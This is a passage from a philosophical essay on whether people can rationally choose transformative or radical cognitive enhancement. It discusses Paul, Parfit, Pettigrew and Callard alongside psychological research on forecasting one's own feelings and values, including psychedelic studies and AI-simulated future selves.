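Agar has this kind of loss in mind when he discusses *transformative change*, which he defines as a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that warrants a significant change in how they evaluate their experiences, beliefs or achievements. One of his examples comes from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), in which aliens take over people's minds and bodies while they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and faith. They think life is much better this way and set about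 converting their neighbours.

Agar says that many transformative changes are *rationally irreversible*. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains that a person who has been through one may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake. The change need not be physically irreversible. Even if a cure were available, the person would not take it, because by their new values nothing is wrong with them.

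However, growing up is often irreversible in the same way. Hardly any adult would take a pill to get back the values she had at six. Agar counts a child's maturing as a positive transformative change, so he needs another way to identify the negative ones. He uses the standards of unenhanced human beings, partly because people value experiences they can imagine having. Someone who has kicked a ball can faintly imagine being Lionel Messi, but not being a Messi enhanced far beyond human limits. Blackford doubts that human beings share enough values to provide such a standard. He points out that many already resent human limits, and few think it important that their values never change.

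Whichever of them is right, the converts' contentment proves as little as that of Paul's vampires. Yet people rely on their future contentment all the time. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes wondering one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and that seemed a perfectly good reason to work.

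Harman then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl considering having a baby. The girl knows that having a baby now would make it harder to get an education, and that she would be a better mother later. She also knows that if she has the child, she will love him and be glad he exists. She concludes that she should have him now. Her reasoning has the same form as Harman's own, but almost everyone will think it is bad.

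Harman denies that the mother's later gladness is a mistake or that love has clouded her judgment. A mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish that she had, because then this child would not exist. Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if a person will reasonably prefer something later, and expects to be no worse informed and no worse a judge of value then, it is reasonable for her to prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a question does not change. But what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom one loves. At fourteen the girl does not yet love the child, so she does not yet have the mother's reason for not wishing she had waited.

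If a fourteen-year-old girl waits to have a baby, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one instead. She therefore cannot decide by predicting whether she will be glad of her choice. Harman holds that she can still choose wrongly, because it would be unreasonable to have a baby at fourteen.

Another of Harman's examples is closer to enhancement because it involves a change of character. She imagines thinking about joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She does not mind being rather lazy, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value these traits. Harman thinks this future approval is no reason to join, though she admits the case is less obvious than the others.

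A successor might be glad of its enhancement for either kind of reason. It might have learned that the original's life was narrower than she had supposed, in which case its gladness would be evidence she should take seriously. Or it might simply have become attached to projects and companions it would never have had otherwise, as the mother became attached to her child. The original could not tell which had happened just from hearing "I'm glad I did it."

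Paul and Cass Sunstein noticed the same problem with a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. The test is whether people approve of the nudge afterwards. As Pettigrew explains, they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Similarly, a company that sold enhancements could get excellent reviews because the enhancements changed its customers' values.

### Holding to one's present values

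Derek Parfit described a young Russian aristocrat in the nineteenth century who takes precautions against his future self. He is a socialist who expects to inherit large estates, and he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals as they grew older. He therefore signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should "think that I cease to exist". Years later he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

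Parfit thinks the wife should refuse, even though someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it. He argues that the middle-aged husband is, in a sense that matters to ethics, no longer the person she made her promise to. Parfit (1973) had already argued that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that personal identity therefore does too. Pettigrew compares the husband to a son, who couldn't release his father from a promise made to his mother.

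The wife could have other reasons to refuse, though. Ulysses's sailors were right to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged, because he had foreseen that he would beg and had told them to ignore it. Nobody thinks he became someone else when he heard the Sirens. The wife might also refuse for the sake of the peasants. So one can agree with Parfit about the promise without believing that a change of values turns a man into someone else.

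An emulation could make a similar arrangement by leaving a backup of itself with a friend and asking her to restore it if the successor stopped caring about certain things, even if the successor begged her not to. The friend would have a harder job than the Russian's wife, who only had to recognise a request to keep some land, because the friend would have to tell whether the successor had abandoned the original's values or found a better way of serving them.

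If Parfit's explanation is right, it also weakens any selfish reason for enhancement. Chan makes this point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the reward would go to someone else. Similarly, if someone chose enhancement to have a more enjoyable life, a different person might end up living that life.

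The young Russian assumes that his present values should govern what he does now. Blackford argues that people have no real alternative to acting on their present values. He does not believe that any values bind everyone regardless of what they want, and a person's future values are not yet hers to act on. This view is not hopelessly conservative, because her present values usually include some openness to change. Children, for example, want to become adults even though they sense that adults care about other things.

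Blackford thinks this openness mostly solves the problem in everyday life. Someone starting medical school has met doctors and has some idea which of her values she is likely to lose, so she can judge by her present values whether she minds. With radical enhancement, she would not know what she was being open to. Blackford compares it to a young American's trip to Europe to find herself, but with much greater risks. He is sympathetic to radical enhancement, but he recommends approaching it through moderate enhancements and, above all, trying to make the worst possible outcome less awful by present standards.

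Ignoring future values altogether may seem rash. Pettigrew imagines a man called Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of violent rides when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now, but he will probably not enjoy it at ninety. If he went only by what he now finds exciting, he would pay. Blackford need not accept that result, because Erik presumably also cares now about whether he will enjoy himself at ninety. On Blackford's view, Erik's future tastes matter to his decision to the extent that he cares about them now. An original could likewise decide for herself how much she cares about pleasing her successor.

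### A vote for every self

Pettigrew includes the values of future selves in a decision. He had spent about ten years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. In a later article, he describes his answer, which was to think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. To evaluate an option, a person multiplies the value each self puts on the outcome by a weight and adds the results, with the weights adding up to 1. The person uses her present beliefs for the probabilities.

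His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, her values will adapt and she will value police work at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay as they are. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self the rest, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71.

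An invented case of enhancement works in much the same way. The original would rather stay as she is, and the successor would be very glad that she did not:

| | Value put on enhancement | Value put on staying |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Successor | 10 | 1 |

Let w be the weight on the original's values and 1 − w the weight on the successor's. Enhancement then scores 2w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 8w. The score for staying depends on whether the successor's values count in a future where it never exists. If they do not, only the original's values count, so staying scores 6 and enhancement wins if w is below 0.5. If they do, staying scores 6w + 1(1 − w), or 1 + 5w, and enhancement wins if w is below 9/13, or about 0.69. At a weight of 0.6, enhancement therefore wins only if the successor's values count even when it never exists.

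Pettigrew adopts the first rule and counts only the selves who exist in the future he is evaluating. He supposes that Aneri the police officer would value conservation work at 1, but he leaves that number out of the sum. This seems sensible, because if the original stays as she is, no successor will exist to be disappointed.

Much then depends on the weights. Pettigrew rejects equal weights for all selves, though they would be the simplest choice, because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. They imply that a person who could make an oppressive government slightly less oppressive should instead learn to love the oppression, if she would end up contented enough. Pettigrew finds this monstrous. An enhanced mind would make the problem worse, because an engineer might be able to set its contentment at any level. If the successor in the example valued its own life at 1,000 instead of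 10, the weighted total would favour enhancement unless the original's values had about 99.6 per cent of the weight. A successor that lived for a thousand years would also have so many future selves that, if all counted equally, they could easily outweigh the original.

Pettigrew's remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present values, at least on the matters that the decision affects. A self with morally intolerable values might get no weight at all. This handles the cases of the contented slave and the engineer, but it brings the theory closer to Blackford's, because the more a successor's values differ from the original's, the closer the original comes to choosing, in effect, by her own values alone. The remedy also requires her to know how far the successor's values are from hers, which is one of the things she hoped to find out.

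According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that it is wrong to treat one's future selves as other people whose interests one has to balance. This objection has some force when the original will become the successor, but much less when someone enhances a copy, because the successor is then somebody else.

Her other objection is that nobody may be able to compare the values of different selves. This is more serious, because both thresholds in the enhancement example, 0.5 and 0.69, assume that the original and the successor measure value on a common scale. Pettigrew agrees that his method needs one, and compares it to averaging temperatures, which must all be in Celsius or all in Fahrenheit. A standard way to measure how much a person values something is to see what risks they would take to get it, but this gives only the proportions among that person's own values. If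 the successor's 10 and 1 were halved to 5 and 0.5, the successor would still make all the same choices. But on Pettigrew's rule, enhancement would then score 5 − 3w, which is always less than 6, so it would never win. If the successor's values were instead doubled to 20 and 2, enhancement would win whenever w was below about 0.78.

Giving every self's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1 would fix the scale only if the best outcome mattered exactly as much to one self as to another. The original has no reason to think it does, and the best thing that could happen to a successor might be something she has never conceived of.

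Even with a common scale, the result can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni would value them the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each gives seeing it an expected value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. If they average their expected values for seeing the film, they should go. But if they first average their values for each kind of film, both kinds are worth −1, and they should stay at home.

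The same thing can happen with the selves of one person. In another of Pettigrew's examples, adopting a child scores 2 if the outcome is described only as "becoming her parent", but 0 if the description also covers whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert. Not adopting scores 1 either way, so adding the detail reverses the advice. Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves would care about. Aneri may be able to do this, because she can talk to police officers. An original could not do it if her successor would care about things for which the original has no concepts.

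## How well do people foresee what a life-changing experience will do to them?

Paul's argument relies on the claim that people cannot imagine a transformative outcome well enough to know what it would be worth to them. Psychologists have long studied how well people predict their own feelings, so there is some evidence to check this claim against. They have done less work on how well people predict their own values, which matters more to an original who wants to know whether her successor will still care about the same things. A man may correctly predict that he will be happy in retirement without foreseeing that he will lose interest in the political party he now gives his weekends to.

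### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. In a typical study, one group predicts how happy they will be after an event, such as a football match or a medical diagnosis, and another group reports how happy they are after it has happened. The difference between the two averages is the forecasting error. People usually overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them.

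If Paul is right, the error should be larger for transformative events. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this by sorting 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. They classed an event as transformative if it met both parts of Paul's definition, and as non-transformative if it met neither and participants had probably been through something similar before. They give a serious disease as an example of the first kind and a football game as an example of the second. They excluded studies that asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness, and studies whose results combined different kinds of event. This left four studies of transformative events, with 926 participants, and 44 studies of non-transformative events, with 4,104.

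The average forecasting error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative events and 0.70 for familiar ones. Mathony and Messerli had decided to treat any difference below 0.24 as negligible, because that was the smallest effect they had found psychologists treating as clinically relevant. They conclude that people forecast transformative experiences badly, but no worse than other experiences, so the transformative nature of an experience cannot be the cause of the errors.

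This is awkward for Paul, though it comes from only four studies. The statistical test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated each participant as a separate observation. But the participants were forecasting their reactions to at most four kinds of event, and the average might have been different for four other kinds.

The wording of the questions in these studies may also hide a difference in how well people forecast transformative and other events. The psychologists who carried out the earlier meta-analysis argue that much of the forecasting error arises because people take the first question to be about how they will feel about the event, while the later question asks how they feel in general. A voter may be right that she will be miserable about her candidate's defeat and still say a week later that she is fairly happy in general. Mathony and Messerli reply that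 the cause of the error doesn't matter because they are only comparing the two kinds of event. But if the wording produces most of the error in both groups, the two averages would look alike even if people were much worse at imagining transformative events.

Some weak evidence suggests that familiarity helps. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, which used virtual reality, people made smaller errors when predicting how aroused they would feel in situations common in everyday life. But the common situations also tended to be emotionally neutral. When the researchers looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral situations separately, the correlations between how common a situation was and the size of the error were no longer significant.

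A person can also predict her happiness accurately without imagining what her life will be like. Someone about to start dialysis might reason that people get used to most things, and predict that in a year she will be about as happy as she is now. She could be right and still have no idea what dialysis is like. Mathony and Messerli admit that they cannot rule out this kind of reasoning, though they think people asked "How will you feel?" are more likely to imagine themselves in the situation. Their result is therefore better evidence about how well people predict their happiness than about how well they imagine their future lives.

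People do not adapt to everything, so an original cannot safely assume that her successor would get used to being enhanced. Coleman (2022), in *Affective forecasting*, argues that people underestimate the importance of conditions that sufferers do not adapt to and that others find hard to imagine, and gives mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples. Nobody knows whether people would adapt to radical enhancement, as they do to moving house, or fail to adapt, as with chronic pain.

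People can predict how much they will enjoy an experience more accurately by asking someone who has had it than by imagining it. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues published two small experiments with undergraduates. In one, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man than when they had information about the man himself. Yet they expected the information about him to be more useful. The result supports the philosophers who answer Paul by appealing to testimony. But the women were students at one university, meeting the same man for the same few minutes, so one woman's reaction was a good guide to another's. A human original and an enhanced successor would have much less in common.

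### Predicting values

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) is the best-known study of whether people foresee changes in their own values. The researchers asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Participants then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time, with the direction chosen at random.

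The researchers compared the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds remembered, and so on up to 58- and 68-year-olds. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty. They found similar gaps for personality (7,519 people) and for tastes and friendships (7,130 people). They called this the *end of history illusion*, because people of every age seem to think they have only now become the person they will always be.

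The "end of history illusion" may not be an illusion, because the older participants might have remembered more change than really happened. The psychology writer Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, complains that the researchers did not follow anyone over time to check. They did compare their personality results with those of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the Americans' two tests was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. Among the study's participants, agreement between present and remembered personality was almost the same, at 0.51, but agreement between present and predicted personality was 0.65. This suggests that people remembered the amount of change about right and predicted too little. However, the Americans had taken a different test, and the researchers made no such check for values.

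In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) used the stronger design that Jarrett had asked for. They compared the changes people predicted in their personality, values and performance with the actual changes, and they too report that people, on average, underestimated how much they would change.

Jarrett's other main objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 4 out of 7 and thinks she is equally likely to end up at 2 or at 6. If she has to give one number, her best guess is 4, so the researchers would record her as expecting no change, although she is certain that she will change. To address this, they asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and the gap remained. But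 they did not ask that question about values. An original would be in a more extreme version of this woman's position, because she might be sure that enhancement would alter her values but be unable to name one that would go up or down.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked 170 adults how much they would pay for a concert. Some were asked about seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time, and others about seeing, within the week, the band that had been their favourite ten years ago. The first group would pay 61 per cent more. The researchers take this to show that people overpay because they expect their tastes to last. Jarrett points out that someone thinking about an old favourite may have seen the band several times already, or disliked its later albums.

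Most of the participants also came from the website of a French television show, and about four in five were women. Even so, the gap appeared in several large samples, and it gives an original reason to distrust any feeling that her values are now settled. She cannot infer from it how much an enhancement would change them. The participants were predicting the effects of ten ordinary years, which everyone past thirty has been through, and the questionnaire covered only ten values that they already understood. If the successor came to value something for which the original has no concept, a questionnaire like this would not measure it.

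### What psychedelics change

Taking a psychedelic drug is in some ways a better model of enhancement than living through ten ordinary years. A person decides to take it on a particular day, the effects last for hours, and some people say afterwards that their values have changed. Albert Hofmann, who created LSD, wrote of meeting a young businessman who thanked him for the drug. The man said he used to have a purely materialistic view of the world, and LSD had given him a feeling for art, literature and philosophy and a deep concern with religious questions.

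*Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) collects 16 studies of changes in values after psychedelic use. People who had taken psychedelics reported caring more about nature, art, spirituality and other people, and less about financial success. In some experiments the changes were still present 14 months later. Kähönen stresses that they follow only some psychedelic experiences and depend heavily on the person and the surroundings. Some people also describe getting back in touch with values they already had, rather than acquiring new ones.

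The evidence varies in quality. Four of the 16 studies were surveys that asked people about their lifetime use of psychedelics. If people who have taken more psychedelics care more about nature, the drugs may be the cause, or people who love nature may be more willing to try them. Four other studies relied on interviews or observation. Six were experiments, which are better evidence of cause and effect. But volunteers can usually tell whether they have had the drug, and many will have heard that it changes people. *Learning from boundlessness*, a 2026 study, recruited people who already thought that psychedelics had transformed them, and asked what had changed "as part of your transformation". Its results may describe such changes well, but they cannot show how common they are.

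Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformative Trip?*, set out to see whether psychedelic experiences fit Paul's definition. They interviewed 26 people, 20 of them women, who had been to retreats where they took psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, or ayahuasca, a plant brew from South America. Twenty described learning something that they felt they could not have learned otherwise. All 20 also reported at least one personal change:

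| Reported change | Participants (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | 19 |
| Desires | 18 |
| Values | 13 |
| Identity | 12 |
| Beliefs | 10 |

The researchers counted fairly modest changes as changes in values. One participant had ended some old friendships that no longer felt close. Others were more committed to their families, or held more firmly to values they had before. The sample was far from random, since nine participants came through personal contacts, and the researchers relied solely on participants' own reports of what had changed.

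Of the 26 participants, 21 said they had been able to make an informed decision beforehand. Many had read about psychedelics, listened to podcasts or questioned the organisers, and one had been reading for four or five years. The researchers grant that a person's feeling that she decided well does not settle whether Paul is right about rational choice. Participants also judged their decision after the retreat, when it may already have changed them, so their judgment has the same weakness as that of Paul's vampires.

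Two of the interviews show that feeling well informed may be weak evidence of foresight. One woman had two "dark" experiences at an ayahuasca retreat, where the leader had pressed her to go deeper. Afterwards she found herself more cold-hearted and confrontational. She did not consider this an improvement, but still thought she had made an informed decision. Another woman felt very well informed, hoped the retreat would help with her depression, and went home to "business as usual". To measure foresight, the researchers would have had to ask people before a retreat how they expected their values to change, then compare their answers with what happened.

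Ethicists disagree about whether patients can consent to psychedelic therapy. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that patients cannot know the effects in advance, including long-term shifts in their outlook, values and priorities. Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that they often know enough, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment is an effective way to do so. This argument is convincing for someone with severe depression and a treatment that has helped others like her. It would not apply to an original who is content with her life and for whom nobody has tested the treatment.

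### Meeting a simulated future self

Some researchers have tried to improve people's foresight by letting them talk to a simulated future self. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school. Participants supplied a photograph, a voice recording and answers to questions about their lives and hopes. Software aged the face by thirty years and copied the voice, and a language model generated the avatar's replies. One group talked to a self who had taken the first option, one to a self who had taken the second, and one to both. Another group talked to both and to a third self, who had followed a path the system generated. Someone choosing between medicine and engineering, for example, might meet a professor of bioengineering. A control group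 imagined the future without an avatar.

People who met only one future self tended to move towards the option that self had taken. Those who met both moved in both directions. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* reports that 20 per cent of those who met three said they would choose the system's new suggestion. The researchers simply asked the control group whether they would take some path they had not considered before, and under 3 per cent said they would. Simon van Baal, a decision scientist, told Science News that the new option might appeal to people's deeper desires or lead them down a bad path. He would have liked the control group to talk to a real person.

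The experiment is evidence that simulated selves are persuasive, but it does not show that they are accurate. Nobody will know for thirty years how the participants' real futures turn out. The researchers assigned each participant a simulated self at random, so the avatars' influence cannot have depended on which option was really better for that person. They also had the avatars describe only good futures, because imagining bad ones can cause distress.

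Participants still gave the avatars an average of 5.58 on a scale of 1 to 7 for helping them see whether a path would be meaningful and true to their values, and 5.16 for visual realism, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But those were their present values, and the system built each future self partly from the participant's current hopes for life in thirty years, including a philosophy of life. If Parfit's young Russian had used it, it would probably have shown him an elderly socialist, without warning him that he might lose his ideals.

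A more ambitious proposal, made in 2026, is to build "digital life models," in which an AI system would simulate how a particular person's life might go under different conditions. It would estimate how likely each outcome is and how much that person would value it, the two quantities needed to calculate an expected value. The proposal's advocates do not know whether such models are feasible, and they count changes in values among the basic difficulties.

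A digital life model would have to learn from people who had lived through the outcome it was predicting. To predict what parenthood would do to a woman, it would need records of people like her from before and after they had children. In effect, it would collect a lot of testimony and pick out the most relevant, which could be a real improvement on asking friends. Moss's pregnant woman, for example, might use it to find out whether she resembles the women who found giving birth miraculous.

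Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that prediction cannot remove a person's uncertainty about what it will mean to become the person who lives the predicted life. A model can estimate someone's chances of success in a career, but the career may change what she counts as success. Ji also worries that a score or probability can make the future look more settled than it is.

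Ji is right that a forecast cannot show people what a new life is like from the inside. If the forecast is reliable, they may still be able to choose well without knowing that, like the contestant on the game show. False confidence is a more serious worry for radical enhancement, because there are no records of radically enhanced people to train a model on. The model might still produce a precise figure for how much the successor would value its life, but the original person would have little more reason to trust that figure than her own guess.

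## Can one aspire to be far more intelligent?

The people in Paul's examples decide at a single moment, weighing the life they have against one they cannot imagine. Agnes Callard thinks people often acquire new values by learning to care about something over time, which she calls *aspiration*. She told the interviewer Richard Marshall that she could not have decided to care about philosophy before she knew what it was, and that by the time she knew, she was already a philosopher. If people can aspire to be far more intelligent, they may have good reasons to begin even though they cannot predict what their successors' lives will be worth.

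### The music student

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and gives her a classmate called Brad. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get one without seeing anything in music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would turn down any shortcut that left her indifferent to music. She senses that symphonies have something worth hearing, though she can't say what it is, even to her own satisfaction. Unlike people who already love music, she needs tricks to keep listening, such as promising herself chocolate if she listens a little longer. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adds that such a student may pinch herself to stay awake, or arrange to meet a friend at the concert hall so that she won't back out and see a movie instead.

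Ambitious people, in Callard's sense, pursue a large goal whose value they already grasp. Someone who wants to make a million dollars, and knows exactly what he will get out of it, will look back after he succeeds on a younger self who wanted the same thing for the same reasons. Jane is not ambitious in this sense, because if she succeeds, she will look back on someone who hardly knew what she was after.

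Callard uses *self-cultivation* to mean changing oneself to serve a value one already has, and Jane is not doing that either. Callard (2017) gives an example from her life in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked, decided this made her a bad guest, and gave up vegetarianism. She even set out to enjoy meat. Her tastes changed, but she valued hospitality throughout. A review of her book in *The Philosophers' Magazine* gives the example of taking a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes. This has the same structure, because the smoker already wants to be rid of the craving.

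Callard began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties. If anyone had asked what she hoped to gain, she thinks she would have said something vague about "a fulfilling life". She memorised dates, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see what was valuable about the subject only through this work.

To explain how such work can be rational, Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, introduced the *proleptic reason*, which a person knows to be an incomplete version of a reason she expects to grasp later. Callard says that it has two faces. The proximate face is whatever appeals to Jane now, such as the grade or the chocolate, and the distal face is the value of music as she will see it if she becomes a music lover. If Jane said she was listening because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming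 a love she does not yet have, and if she said she was listening for the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard also denies that Jane has both reasons in the way that someone might go to the store for milk and for the exercise. A person who had both in full would already love music, so it would be strange for her to enroll in a class to learn to love it.

On the standard theory of rational choice, Jane should do whatever best satisfies her present preferences, and the movie would probably do that better than the symphony. Callard concludes that the theory leaves out the kind of rationality people use when learning what to want.

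### The paradox of self-creation

Callard adapts an old doubt from the philosopher Galen Strawson about whether anyone can do what Jane is trying to do. Suppose a man acquires a new value. If it follows from values he already had, he has only worked out what he was already committed to, and has created nothing. For example, he may want to be healthy, learn that running would keep him healthy, and come to value running. If the new value doesn't follow from his old ones, it came to him by accident, by a whim or through other people's influence, so he has changed but hasn't changed himself.

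Choice alone does not explain how people come to have their values. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for his country. His choice would shape the rest of his life, but he must have cared about both already, or he would not have been torn. To explain how he came to care about them, we would have to look at a younger self, and the same problem would arise. If we go back far enough, we reach a self too young to create anything.

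Callard answers that people can partly grasp a value before they have it. A man who ends up in Osaka by chance may become interested in fine cooking because the food there is exceptional. He then spends years developing his palate because he has an inkling of something good, knows that he does not fully understand it, and wants to understand it better. Chance does not explain those years of effort, and he need not have held any earlier value from which a passion for food would follow.

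If this is right, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, which reverses the usual order. When a smoker resolves to quit, his earlier self makes a rule that his later self has to keep. Jane instead looks up to the music lover she hopes to become and tries to live up to her. Her love of music can therefore be both new, because it does not depend on her old values, and her own doing, because her earlier efforts make sense as steps towards it. Pinching oneself at a concert is normally a sign of not appreciating music. Jane's pinching counts as a response to the value of music only because she is trying to become someone who can listen without it.

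Jane goes to the concert hall because of her present desires, so this account doesn't require the future to cause the past. Her later self provides only the standard for judging whether those desires were leading her in the right direction.

### Do ordinary reasons explain it?

Katsafanas agrees that people sometimes set out to acquire new values, but he doubts that explaining this requires a special kind of reason. He once detested running. He liked being outside, clearing his head and facing a challenge, but at every moment of every run he wanted to stop. As he kept at it, running became easier and he began to notice things he had missed, such as the satisfaction of holding to a course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. At each stage he had enough reason to run, and over time his reasons changed and multiplied. He thinks the same could be true of Jane.

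Callard might well call this self-cultivation, as she does joining a gym for one's health, because Katsafanas also began with things he already valued. Katsafanas's other objections do not depend on the example. He points out that reasons often combine without just adding up. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him, and he also wants to win. He would not be satisfied with defeating children, or with making things hard for himself by putting rocks in his socks. Each desire modifies the other, and nobody thinks this calls for a new theory of reasons.

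Katsafanas also thinks it is normal to understand one's goals only in part. A man arguing with a friend knows they are arguing about who was at fault, but he may not know that jealousy or an old resentment is driving him. He is still arguing intentionally. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her, that she would like to be able to explain why, and that people she respects love it. Those are intelligible reasons to take a class.

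Callard responded to her critics in the 2021 journal symposium for which Katsafanas wrote his review, but her book already argues against explaining aspiration one action at a time. If we say that Jane sat through an opera because she had promised herself a chocolate bar, and explain everything else she did in the same way, then her eventual love of music becomes a by-product of many small actions rather than something she had been aiming at. This is a good objection to an explanation that mentions only chocolate, but it is less effective against Katsafanas, because Jane's wish to understand what other people hear in music could guide her from beginning to end.

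Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, thinks Callard overemphasizes the student's ignorance and overlooks what the student does understand. The student in Callard's account seems to respect music without enjoying it, so it is unclear why she ever started. Wolfson prefers Diotima's account of love in Plato's *Symposium*. In that account, wise people do not pursue wisdom, because they have it, and completely ignorant people do not pursue it either. Those who love wisdom are somewhere in between. On this view, Jane has already heard something she likes in music, and that is enough to keep her going.

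Katsafanas and Wolfson seem to be right that Callard has not shown the need for a new kind of reason. But they agree with her that people can sensibly work towards a value they only partly understand. All three rely on that partial understanding, so an original who aspired to be far more intelligent would need at least some idea of what she was aspiring to.

### Going where nobody has gone

Many of the things people want from greater intelligence do not involve aspiration. The researcher who wanted a successor clever enough to cure malaria is ambitious, since she already knows why a cure would be good. A doctor who wants a better memory for the sake of her patients is cultivating herself. If enhancement also changed what these two cared about, that would be a side effect. Callard says that people who foresee such a side effect treat it as a drawback. For example, someone who expects a job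 to make her cynical will take it only if she thinks the good she can do there outweighs the cynicism. The malaria researcher would find such a drawback hard to weigh, because she would not know which of her values were at risk.

An aspirant would want intelligence for the sake of something she cannot yet appreciate. An amateur, for example, might suspect that higher mathematics has a beauty she is too slow to see. If an enhancement enabled her to follow Emmy Noether's work, she would be in much the same position as Jane. She could read what mathematicians have written about the subject, ask them questions and try to see what they see. But that enhancement would be only moderate in Agar's sense.

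Someone who aspires to more than human intelligence has nobody to learn from. Katsafanas remarks in passing that every aspirant Callard discusses has clear models of what it would be to possess the value, and that she never considers anyone who aspires to value something that nobody else does. Callard's account relies heavily on these models. Jane cannot leave the appreciation of music to her teacher in the way that a patient, who already knows that she wants to be well, can leave medicine to her doctor. But she needs the teacher at first, and relies on him less and less over time.

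Blackford therefore says that choosing radical enhancement would be closer to what Callard calls adventure than to aspiration. In the interview with Marshall, Callard explains that a young person who goes to Europe to find herself puts herself in a position to be influenced by the values she encounters, whereas an aspirant tries to acquire a particular value. Blackford adds that this would be different in a society where many people had already been radically enhanced, because they could serve as role models.

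However, someone with nobody to imitate can still have a definite aim. The first person to love chess presumably came to it from other games. A mathematician might similarly aspire to understand prime numbers more deeply than any human ever has. She would have no teacher, but she would know what she was aiming for and have much more than an inkling of its value. Blackford's description fits better if the original simply wants to be a much greater mind and to find out what such minds care about.

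Callard thinks people can sometimes aspire without a definite aim. Many of her students leave college interested in philosophy, a subject they had not heard of when they arrived, and she came to classics through physics. She thinks this is possible because colleges are unusual institutions. They teach almost everything a student might turn out to want to learn, surround students with people who have mastered each subject, and for a few years don't expect them to produce anything useful. The first radically enhanced mind would have no such college. Later ones might, if earlier ones taught them, but they could then pick up any of their teachers' mistakes about what is worth caring about.

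### Overnight or over ten years

Suppose an engineer enhances an emulation while it is switched off, and the successor starts up with a passion for something the original had never heard of. The original may have asked for the procedure, but she did none of the work of coming to care about the new thing. Callard follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in counting a change as a person's own if she makes it in response to what she takes to be reasons. The successor might later find excellent reasons for its passion, but they would not explain how the passion arose. Robert Noggle, a philosopher whom Callard quotes, classes "nefarious brain surgery" with sudden injury. If such a change is radical enough, he says, we might properly say that it has destroyed one self and replaced it with another.

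Callard says that people cannot operate on their own character from the outside, as a doctor might operate on his own anaesthetised leg. An emulation that could edit its own program might come close, but it would choose its edits using the values it had at the time, so this would be self-cultivation at best.

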